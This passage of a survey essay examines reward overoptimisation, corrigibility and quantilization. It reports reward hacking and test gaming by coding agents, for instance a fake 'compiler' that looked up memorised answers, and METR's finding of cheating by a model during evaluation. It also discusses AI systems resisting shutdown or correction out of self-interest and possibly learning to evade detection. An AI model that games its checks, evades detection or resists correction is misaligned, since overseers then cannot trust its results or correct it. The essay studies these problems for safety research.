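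The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore strong, but the exact formula is less certain. A line in log M explained 99.0% in the same test, and did slightly better than √(log M) when the smallest proxy learned from noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the √(log M) formula is right, doubling the largest dataset would raise that term by less than 3%.

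The theory also explains why the gain in true reward is limited, but not why true reward can fall. In the proof that the limit is nearly achievable, the proxy gives each answer its expected true reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. Overoptimisation requires a proxy that is wrong in a more systematic way, as trained networks often are. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing answers. They leave testing with human preferences and training the language model itself to future work.

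### Does a more accurate reward model give a better result?

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that a reward model's test error indicates how well it will withstand optimisation. Reward models with the same test error seemed to withstand it about equally well, whether they had reached that error by being larger or by training on more data.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite when they compared two kinds of judge for creative writing. Both are language models that read two stories and name the better one, but one kind writes out its reasoning first. The researchers trained both on verdicts from a gold model with 32 billion parameters. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test. The researchers then used each judge to train a model that repeatedly wrote two stories and learned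 to favour the one the judge chose. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with the less accurate, verdict-only judge reached the higher peak gold rating.

One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501, a gap at which the better version would win about 85% of direct comparisons. By then, a writer whose judge was the same kind but had no special training was rated higher, at 542. Stopping the judge's own training early could also help. A judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

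This doesn't prove that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model belongs to the same model family and gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share more preferences with the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked another language model to compare a sample of the stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

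The gold model is itself a proxy: it learned from votes on Reddit stories and agrees with those votes on only 79% of story pairs it had not seen. In one setting where the verdict-only judge did better, 94% of the stories its writer produced at its peak rating began with the same line. A human reader would probably enjoy such a collection less than its rating suggests. The gold model compares stories two at a time, so it cannot penalise sameness across the whole set.

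Gao and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness. It measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. The second gap includes cases where people choose an answer that only appears to meet their wishes. Actual quality could therefore fall even if the gold score rises throughout an experiment. The theorems on nearly correct objectives need the distance from human values, which none of these studies measures.

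The two experiments also gave different results on whether the size of the model being optimised affects when it peaks. Gao and colleagues found that language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With a reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter writer peaked after about 130 training steps, and their 4-billion-parameter writer after about 320. A larger model may change more in each step, so both results could be right, but they give little basis for predicting what much larger models would do.

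### Which errors matter during training

Reward errors differ in how they affect training, which may be one reason why accuracy predicts so little. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. These methods make an output more likely if its reward is above the model's current average and less likely if it is below. In the simplest case they analyse, the tendency to produce an output changes at the rate

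probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward).

Because this rate depends on probability, training can favour a common, fairly good output over a rare, excellent one. Suppose a language model gives the best answer 1% of the time, a fairly good one 20% of the time, and bad ones otherwise. If their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, the average reward is −0.62. At first, the tendency towards the fairly good answer grows more than seventeen times as fast as the tendency towards the best one. Once the model almost always gives the fairly good answer, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best answer is very rare, so further training barely changes the model.

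Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the fairly good answer a reward of −1. Only the best answer is then above average, and training moves towards it directly. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. They sort errors by their effect on training:

| Error in the proxy | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful: training can settle on the bad output |
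| A common bad output gets a middling score | Harmful: training can stall there |
| An output other than the best gets a wrong score that is still below the starting average | Harmless: it rarely becomes more likely |
| An output the model almost never produces gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A common, fairly good output gets a low score | Can help: training avoids stalling there |

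An error that affects only rare outputs can be harmless in a short training run and disastrous in a long one. Cross and colleagues' spiked proxies overrate outcomes that may be extremely rare, and unlimited optimisation still finds them. Shang and colleagues guarantee only that such errors have little effect up to a chosen training time. For each extra unit of time, their bound requires the affected outputs to be at least 22,000 times rarer at the start.

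The analysis assumes a single prompt, exact calculation of each training step and a model much simpler than a neural network. To see whether it was still useful, the researchers trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the gold standard. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes about outputs scoring below the language model's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

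In another experiment, a language model had to satisfy two constraints in every answer, such as starting with a verb. A partial-credit reward gave half a point for each constraint, and an all-or-nothing reward gave one point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one under partial credit, but learned both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. With some other pairs of constraints, the model learned quickly under partial credit and failed under the all-or-nothing reward. A designer therefore needs to know what the language model already does to choose the better reward.

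### Weights, selection and prompts

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, and best-of-n sampling selects among its outputs. A third method rewrites the prompt, the instructions and examples the model receives with every task. Wahi argues that all three can exploit the same error in a score. If a judge overrates long answers, reinforcement learning can make the model wordier, best-of-n sampling can select the longest answers, and a prompt optimiser can add an instruction to elaborate.

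Wahi builds on a hypothesis from *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field. The hypothesis is that a score compresses a rich goal into a limited signal, and optimisation amplifies whatever the compression got wrong. The survey reports that models trained directly on preference data get worse in a similar way as they move further from the original model, even without a separate reward model.

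Wahi compares the methods in a small model with five outputs.

| Output | Base probability | Target value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The Boltzmann optimiser represents training the weights. To represent prompting, Wahi uses a single parameter that shifts probability towards either end of the list, up to a fixed limit. The average target value starts at 0.31 and changes as follows.

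| Method | Proxy A, at the peak | Proxy A, at the strongest setting | Proxy B, at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann optimiser | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n sampling | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Single dial | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Proxy A overrates rare outputs, so moderate optimisation helps, and best-of-n sampling gets its best result with only eight samples. The dial can't concentrate on output e alone, so it avoids the later fall. Proxy B overrates the most common output. All three methods do harm with it, and even choosing the better of two samples lowers the average to 0.18. A limited optimiser is therefore safer only if it can't reach the outputs that the proxy overrates.

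Both proxies have a largest error of 0.9, but their average error, weighted by base probability, is about 0.05 for A and 0.46 for B. A test on ordinary outputs would therefore probably reveal the problem with B, which does harm immediately, but miss the one with A, which does harm only under stronger optimisation.

The model's numbers are invented, and a real prompt can't be adjusted like a dial. Wahi's practical example is a system that revises its own prompts. One revision copied a judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change. This single case had no controlled comparison, but it shows that an optimiser can exploit a judge without changing a language model's weights. Prompts are easier to inspect than weights, though their effects can still be hard to predict.

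### Capable models and task scores

In programming, the proxy is often a set of automated tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding systems 30 large tasks, from a data parser to an operating system kernel. The systems could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The systems passed nearly all the visible tests but failed many of the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates was at most 21 percentage points on tasks needing fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but reached 100 points on some needing more than 25,000.

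Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it also includes failures that involve no gaming, such as a program whose features work separately but not together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from lack of skill. But some of it was clearly exploitation. One system produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. Giving the systems more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

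Greater skill doesn't remove the incentive to exploit a score. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It counts as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any strategy that the task forbids. The detected rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was higher than for any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts:

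| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. Excluding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, so the rule for scoring exploits affects the result more than most differences between models would.

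METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can influence how often the model cheats. It found it somewhat reassuring that the bad behaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models showed much less of it, METR says it could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

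## Can an agent with a nearly right objective correct it?

In the experiments with language models, the proxies stayed fixed while the models learned to exploit errors in them. A system with the goal of making its objective match the target might instead help people find and remove those errors. Designers would then need an objective good enough to start the correction and harmless enough until it was finished, rather than one that is safe to optimise forever.

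The *basin of attraction* of a point is the set of starting positions from which a process ends up there. Suppose each round of revision turns an error of size e into one of size 2e². An error of 0.4 shrinks to 0.32, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.01, while an error of 0.6 grows to 0.72, then 1.04, and keeps growing. The edge of the basin is at 0.5. Close to the edge, a tiny difference in the starting error can decide whether the error shrinks or grows, but well inside the basin it hardly matters.

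### Accepting correction

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that willingness to be corrected has a broad basin of this kind. He calls a system *corrigible* if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes, stay informed and keep control of their resources.

Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so they would pass on any distortion in their objective. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it can still recognise that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Christiano concludes that a range of similar preferences leads into the same basin of attraction. He compares building AI this way to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance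 beam.

The argument depends on why the system accepts correction. Christiano has in mind a system that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference for staying in control. It turns off when someone presses the switch because that is what the person wants at that moment. Predicting what the person wants at that moment takes much less knowledge of human values than planning a good future does. Christiano warns that if a system instead shared people's long-term values and accepted correction only because this served those values, even a slight difference in values would make the system and its overseer adversaries.

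How close an objective is to human values therefore doesn't determine whether it is inside the basin. An assistant that wrongly believes its owner prefers cheap flights to comfortable ones will change its mind when told. But an assistant with a fixed aim of bringing about a good life may not accept correction, even if its idea of a good life is nearly perfect.

Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations. Gradual drift is another danger. Suppose a system that defers to one person becomes attached to a second person, and adopts a rule never to help anyone harm the second. The rule causes no problems at the time, but the system now has an exception to its deference and a reason to resist corrections that would remove it. Training may not remove such exceptions, because people can't observe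 a system's motives directly.

### Working out that the objective is wrong

In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024), Roger Dearnaley makes the bolder claim that any sufficiently capable system that starts close enough to alignment would take up *value learning*, treating human values as unknown and gathering evidence about them. The system would have to accept that fallible people made its objective, that they would want it to match their own, that any mismatch is a design flaw, and that their wishes come before its own. Dearnaley states all this in 231 words, and thinks the basin, or range of starting points that are close enough, is moderately large because it requires so little.

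A follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, divides the argument into 23 steps and lists the knowledge a system would need for each. The table groups them.

| Steps | What the system must accept | Main background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | It is an agent with limited capacity, so it makes mistakes | Theory of agents, probability, limits of computation |
| 4–5 | A made object gets its purpose from its makers | Evolution, engineering design |
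| 6–9 | Its makers were fallible, so its objective probably has flaws | History of AI, expert opinion |
| 10–11 | It should decide as its makers would if they were more capable | Theory of delegation, engineering |
| 12–13 | Its makers are an evolved species and would regard extinction as extremely bad | Biology, evolutionary psychology |
| 14 | Its present objective can't judge a proposed replacement | Logic, approximate Bayesian reasoning |
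| 15–18 | It should improve its objective together with people, allow shutdown, and make sure each new version still accepts the argument | AI engineering, risk, repeated processes |
| 19–23 | It must study whose preferences count, how to combine them and how people err | Psychology, economics, politics, ethics |

The system must accept the argument and care about the result, and successive updates must make progress without leaving the basin. Dearnaley describes this as a large and difficult research project, so a system too weak to contribute to research doesn't qualify.

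Step 14 is meant to answer the worry that an optimiser will defend its objective. Any consistent objective scores better than the alternatives by its own standard, so a change of objective will always score badly under the old one and well under the new one. Neither score is evidence about which objective is closer to what people want. Dearnaley concludes that a capable system would ignore both scores and use ordinary scientific reasoning to estimate how far each objective is from what people want.

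A commenter on *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* objected that the argument uses "purpose" to mean both the reason people made a system and the goal the system pursues. A system could understand that the two differ and keep its goal anyway. Dearnaley agreed that the hard part is getting a system that reliably acts on its makers' purpose.

This objection also applies to step 14. The old objective's answer correctly identifies which choice scores higher on the old objective, but not which objective is closer to human values. A system that cares only about that score could therefore have all the background knowledge in the table and still keep the old objective.

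Dearnaley recognises this limit when he describes the edge of the basin. A system with as much self-interest as an evolved animal might agree that its self-interest is a design flaw and decide to keep it, while a system with only a little would agree to have it removed. An unstable balance point lies somewhere in between. He argues that this point must be at a significant level of self-interest, because it takes a strong motive to persist in an obvious mistake. But the self-interest is a mistake by the makers' standards, not the system's own, so how far the basin extends depends on how much the system already cares about the makers' standards. Dearnaley expects language models to pick up self-interest from human writing.

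### What an optimiser loses by accepting correction

An agent that maximises a fixed objective has a reason to resist any change that would lower its score. The size of the drop depends on how its present objective rates the outcome that people want. If the present and target objectives differ by at most ε on every outcome, switching to the target lowers the agent's score under its present objective by at most 2ε. The same proof limits people's loss.

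An agent can lose little by accepting correction, as measured by its own objective, even when the error in that objective is disastrous. The junction controller scores the crash at 1.0 and the straight run at 0.9, so accepting correction would lower its score by 0.1, while the operators would gain 0.9. It would resist correction without a penalty for doing so, but a modest penalty would be enough to change its choice. A modest penalty would make no difference to a system that maximises smiles. That system would lose nearly everything by accepting correction, because a world of happy people contains almost none of the smiles it could otherwise produce.

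Christiano answers that an objective can include the overseer's preferences about changing that objective. Some researchers propose making corrigibility a system's only goal, since any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. These designs remove the conflict if training produces them, but a system with a different goal could behave the same way as long as people could correct it.

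### An error in the rule for learning values

Suppose designers do succeed in making a system treat its objective as an estimate. They still have to define what it is an estimate of. Arbital calls such a definition a *meta-utility function*, a rule that determines which utility function the system should adopt as it learns. The article distinguishes three things:

- V, what people truly value;
- T, the formal target that the designers tell the system to learn;
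- U, the system's current estimate of T.

Learning brings U closer to T but doesn't change the gap between T and V. If T overrates some outcome, a strong optimiser will tend to find it, just as it would with a fixed proxy.

An agent's uncertainty about its objective protects people only until the agent resolves it. In Arbital's example, the designers define values by reference to the human brain, and the definition turns out to favour giving everyone heroin. At first the system isn't sure what the definition implies, so it treats a shout of "stop" as evidence and holds back. Once it has scanned a brain in full detail, it knows what the definition requires, so the shout is no longer evidence and gives it no reason to hold back.

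The protection disappears as the system's uncertainty falls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that T gives heroin 1.0 and ordinary life 0.8, and that the system subtracts twice its uncertainty from each estimate. Early on, its uncertainty is 0.3 about heroin and 0.05 about ordinary life, so the scores are 0.4 and 0.7, and it chooses ordinary life. When both uncertainties have fallen to 0.01, the scores are 0.98 and 0.78, and it chooses heroin. The choice changes because the system has learned what its designers told it to learn, not because its values have drifted.

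Permanent uncertainty has its own problems. If no evidence can settle what T is, human protests aren't evidence either. A system cautious enough to avoid every possible error may never act, and frustrated designers might switch off its caution in cases that seem safe.

Dearnaley replies that value learning converges by construction, provided the system's initial beliefs aren't badly wrong. That is reasonable if the system can represent the true values and is roughly right about how behaviour reveals them. If it is wrong about that, more evidence can make it more confident in the wrong answer. He also thinks a very capable and well-aligned system may reasonably ask for proof before obeying a shutdown command, since a small child might have given it. But a system that is very confident in the wrong T would ask for the same proof. Christiano's version has an advantage because a system that follows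 the overseer's present wishes still has a reason to stop even when it has nothing left to learn about the overseer's brain.

### When there is no single target

The direction of improvement may also be unclear. A commenter told Dearnaley that no perfect objective may exist, and that reasoning as if one did can lead to strange decisions. Dearnaley replied that if two slightly different objectives both count as full alignment, a system far from both can still move closer to both. It has to choose between them only when it gets near enough for their directions to diverge.

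On a flat map, one can always move closer to both A and B unless one is already on the straight line between them. The ambiguity therefore leaves an error no larger than the distance from A to B. But a small error guarantees a good outcome only if objectives that are close together lead to similarly good outcomes. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both good rules, but driving down the middle is dangerous even though it is closer to each rule than they are to each other. Similarly, a system that stopped halfway between two good objectives could do worse than one that picked either.

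### Evidence from language models

Dearnaley asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, what should happen if an AI system wanted something its makers didn't. It answered that the makers would want the error corrected, and he first took this to mean that GPT-4 was inside the basin. After testing it on the harder steps, he judged that it was close but perhaps not quite inside. These answers show that a model can state the argument, but not that it would act on it. GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of human writing that contains the conclusion.

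Evidence about behaviour suggests the opposite, but it is also weak. Neth notes some signs from 2025 that language models resist shutdown, and adds that it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Role-play could still do damage if the model had real tools, but it is weak evidence that the model has a settled objective to defend. Resisting shutdown is also different from resisting the repair of an error in one's objective. Dearnaley suggests testing the latter more directly, by trying to reduce a system's self-interest in a secure environment and seeing whether it lets you. He thinks this is necessary because a deceptive system's own account of its goals is unreliable.

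### Replacing the proxy from outside

People can also correct an objective without the system's help, as long as the system doesn't stop them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that optimising a fixed proxy drives omitted features to their minimum, also study designers who inspect the world at regular intervals. At each inspection, the designers can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

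In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a system could destroy a large amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in a rewarded one before even the earliest inspection. Switching the system off at once then gives the best guarantee. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which lowers an omitted feature only to free resources for the rewarded ones.

The designers should then reward the most sensitive features, those that add the most value per unit of resources. Resources then move to where they do more good, so as long as the world stays close to its present state, any change that raises the proxy also raises the target. The designers must update the proxy before the world moves too far from that state, so the system must act slowly enough for them to keep up.

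Their recommender example, again starting from scores of 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, shows why speed matters. The designers reward revenue and engagement because the scarcest features are the most sensitive. If the system lowers diversity and well-being equally, total value rises from 18 to its maximum of 20, when every score is 5. Designers who inspect at that point can stop. If they next look when revenue and engagement have each reached 7, diversity and well-being have each fallen to 1 and the total is 16, less than at the start.

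Even timely inspections may not lead to the best state. If the system lowers only well-being, three features end up at about 4.6 each while diversity stays at 6, for a total of 19.86. No two features are then more sensitive than all the others, so the guarantee no longer applies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that another method reaches the best state. At each update, the designers reward only the most sensitive and the least sensitive feature, and the system holds everything else constant. From the same starting point, four updates are enough if the system has time to finish optimising each pair.

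| Pair rewarded | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Revenue, diversity | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
| Engagement, well-being | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| Revenue, engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neth objects that the method needs the measurements whose absence made a proxy necessary. In the example, two of the four updates reward well-being, the feature that is hardest to measure. Whoever applies the method must also know every feature's sensitivity in every state, which requires measuring the target, and must hold constant features that they may be unable to observe.

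The objection defeats the guarantee of reaching the best state, but it is weaker against updating in general. People can often tell that a community has become unhappy without being able to measure its well-being. Neth's remedy, which he calls chill optimisation, requires only that people notice when things get worse. They then stop, build a better proxy and try again. He admits that this does not guarantee improvement, because the first proxy might do harm immediately. The damage may also appear late or have some other cause, such as a natural disaster, and then people will stop at the wrong time or blame the wrong thing.

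### How fast correction has to be

Grace points out that nobody knows how close an objective must be to human values to be close enough. If people keep correcting the objective, the answer depends on how fast they remove errors compared with how fast the system gains influence.

Suppose the harm a system does each year is proportional to its error multiplied by its influence, and its influence doubles every year. If the error halves every six months, the harm halves every year. If the error takes 18 months to halve, the harm doubles every three years. Near a smooth peak, however, the loss depends on the square of the error, so even the slower correction would halve the harm every three years.

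A system's growing influence can also end correction, because the system may become able to block changes or people may come to depend on it too much to interrupt it. If that happens when its influence has grown fiftyfold, people have about 5.6 years to correct it. About 7% of the original error would then remain permanently at the slower rate of correction, compared with 0.04% at the faster rate.

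Grace gives several reasons why AI systems' influence might grow slowly. People who use AI tools may be nearly as capable as independent AI agents, and a smaller gap would make any loss of control slower and easier to counteract, for instance by subsidising human involvement. Most human power comes from knowledge and technology that whole societies have built up, and the income from an AI system's work may go to its owners. People will also hesitate to rely on systems whose values they can't check. But she expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating with one another, which would make their influence grow faster.

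The rate of correction is harder to estimate, because people usually discover an error through its effects. Some of the worst errors concern outcomes that only a powerful optimiser can reach, so they may have no visible effects while the system is weak. People could start repairing such an error only once the system was strong enough to exploit it, and they might have little time to do so.

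## What is gained and lost by optimising less hard?

If people may be too slow to correct a flawed objective, a system could pursue it less aggressively. *Aligned AI Needs Slack* argues informally that an AI that accepts a wide range of outcomes, instead of striving for the single best one, has no incentive to trick its creators. A commenter replied that it has no incentive not to, either. A system that is indifferent between a huge number of outcomes still has to bring about one of them, so its behaviour depends on how it chooses among them.

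*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the *quantilizer*, a design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor that specifies how to choose among high-scoring actions. It starts from a base distribution that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, ranks those actions by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a full optimiser over the actions in that distribution.

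### A cap on every action

Write p(a) for the base probability of an action and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Actions in the top fraction have Q(a) = p(a)/q, an action on the boundary has less, and the rest have zero. So Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the base distribution.

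Suppose people take some harmful action one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 1% takes that action at most one time in ten thousand, even if it has the highest proxy score and nobody knows it is harmful.

At the railway junction, where the unoptimised controller crashes the trains one time in a thousand, quantilizing gives these results:

| Fraction q | Probability of a crash | Expected target value |
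|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.3% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The operators can choose a sensible q without knowing where the proxy is wrong. If the proxy overrates outcomes by at most k on average under the base distribution, the expected target value is at least the quantilizer's expected proxy score minus k/q. Here k is 0.001. The guaranteed minimum is 0.81 at q = 1% and rises to 0.897, about the best available, at q = 1/3.

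Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee when we know only this average. A method that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely can lose more, because that action might account for the whole cost. Among methods that stay within the cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score, because it raises the probabilities of the top-scoring actions to the cap before it uses any others.

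*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building something similar by drawing 1/q candidates from a generative model and returning the best. This method, best-of-n sampling, respects the same cap because it can return an answer only if that answer is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n times the answer's base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same guarantee as a 1% quantilizer. In the junction example, it crashes the trains 9.5% of the time.

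If a designer knows that the proxy's accuracy falls quickly near the top, it can be optimal to discard the highest scorers too, as noted in a reply to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* Discarding the top 1% at the junction would remove the crash altogether, but in a case where the rare top scorers really were the best outcomes, the same rule would remove them.

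### Where the cap gives too little protection

The guarantee applies only to costs that are never negative, but people's ordinary behaviour may have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose half of all actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and half a hidden harm of 10, so the hidden effects average zero under the base distribution. If the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 takes only harmful actions and loses 10 every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If harms have a limit but benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from a quantilizer in between.

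The problem in this example is that benefits can cancel harms. The average *size* of the proxy's error is 10, and limiting that average would have restored the guarantee while showing how weak it was. But people's acceptable behaviour shows only that the net effect is small.

The base distribution must also be safe. If 1% of its actions are disastrous and the proxy ranks them highest, a 1% quantilizer will always take a disastrous action. A base learned from human behaviour can include actions that no trusted person would take, because a careful predictor gives some probability to anything it can't rule out. Suppose a person has had 998 opportunities to take some drastic action and has never taken it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such predictions, gives a one in a thousand chance that they will take it next time. A 1% quantilizer could raise that to 10%, even if the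 person would never take the action.

A KL penalty has the same weakness. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that staying close to a Bayesian model of a trusted policy doesn't ensure staying close to the policy itself. In the example, an agent that always takes the drastic action diverges from the predictor by only 6.9 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite. More data helps very slowly, and the divergence from the predictor would be only 13.8 nats after a million opportunities.

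Repetition weakens the protection further. A risk of one in ten thousand per choice becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster over ten thousand independent choices, compared with 1% for the base distribution. The risk can be greater still when plans have several steps. Suppose a harmful plan needs three unusual steps, and the base distribution takes each 1% of the time, completing the plan one time in a million. A system that quantilizes each step separately at 1% could take all three every time. Quantilizing over complete plans at 1% would keep the probability of the harmful plan to at most one in ten thousand.

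*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to whole policies in a Markov decision process and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The paper represents the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward, which assumes that total harm is the sum of the harm from each step. Harm caused by a combination of individually harmless steps fits this assumption only if each state records the steps already taken.

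Carey tested quantilizers trained on human play in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy. Full optimisers exploited all three proxies. A car rewarded for being further to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of heading for the finish, a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points. Quantilizers did better than the optimisers on the true goal in every task. However, they did somewhat worse than simple imitation in the car and pinball tasks, and only the strictest quantilizer clearly did better than imitation with the hopping robot.

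Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, so these results are weak evidence for the theory. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from a sample of games and only approximated the intended distribution. The pinball data contained 380 games, so the top 10% was just 38 games.

### Optimising for the worst plausible objective

A quantilizer is one answer to a more general problem. Let N be the set of objectives that might be the target. A cautious designer could choose the policy π that solves

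maximise over π: the minimum over R in N of the expected value of R under π.

If the target objective is in N, the policy's value under that objective is at least its minimum across N. The objectives in N don't each have to be safe to optimise alone, because the policy only has to perform acceptably under all of them at once. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) applies this approach to learning from an expert's demonstrations. It looks for a policy that performs well under every reward function in a given class by solving for the equilibrium of a game.

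The result depends heavily on the choice of N. Suppose the operators at the junction know only that their proxy has the right value for at least three of the four outcomes. Any single outcome they choose might be the one the proxy gets wrong, and be worth nothing, so they do best to randomise. The best mixture guarantees an expected value of 0.565 and crashes the trains 28% of the time. Leaving the controller unoptimised would have given 0.67. If the operators know instead that the same proxy's average error is at most 0.001 under the base distribution, a quantilizer guarantees 0.897.

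A wide neighbourhood of plausible objectives also makes an agent overly cautious. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 0.6 under every plausible objective, and a new plan is worth between 0.9 − w and 0.9 + w, depending on the objective. The agent tries the new plan only if w is below 0.3, however likely the new plan is to be better. If the plausible objectives disagree enough about every plan, the agent will prefer to do nothing.

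Nobody can list every plausible objective for a language model, so developers train an *ensemble* of several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of error. They can use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty from the average:

score = average of the models' scores − λ · standard deviation of the scores.

The invented scores below show how this could work at the junction, with λ = 1.

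| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both run straight | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Crash | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Optimising the plain average leads to a train crash, while optimising either cautious score leads to both trains going straight on. The cautious scores work here because one model overrates the crash less than the others. If all three models gave the crash 1.0, it would rank first in every column.

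Aouad and colleagues cite several earlier papers as evidence that ensembles and pessimistic scoring can reduce overoptimisation. How much these methods help should depend on whether the models make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models from different pretraining runs often chose different answers, which is useful in an ensemble. But models that learn from the same people's judgements will tend to share those people's mistakes. Neth similarly notes that every proxy in a set can omit a feature if nobody can measure it.

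### Penalising rare outcomes more heavily

A correlation between proxy and target under the base policy is easier to establish than a list of plausible objectives. Laidlaw and colleagues define proxies by such a correlation, and show that a learned reward should meet the definition if it generalises well to new cases from its training distribution. The correlation may not hold far from the base policy, so the optimiser has to stay near it. KL divergence is the usual measure of nearness, but if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the optimiser can exploit them while KL divergence stays small.

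Chi-squared divergence (χ²) gives a guarantee. Let U be the proxy and V the target, both standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation.

1. Split the proxy into U = r·V + √(1 − r²)·W, where W is uncorrelated with V and also has a standard deviation of 1.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no new policy can raise the average of W above √χ².
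3. The average of V under the new policy is therefore at least (average of U − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

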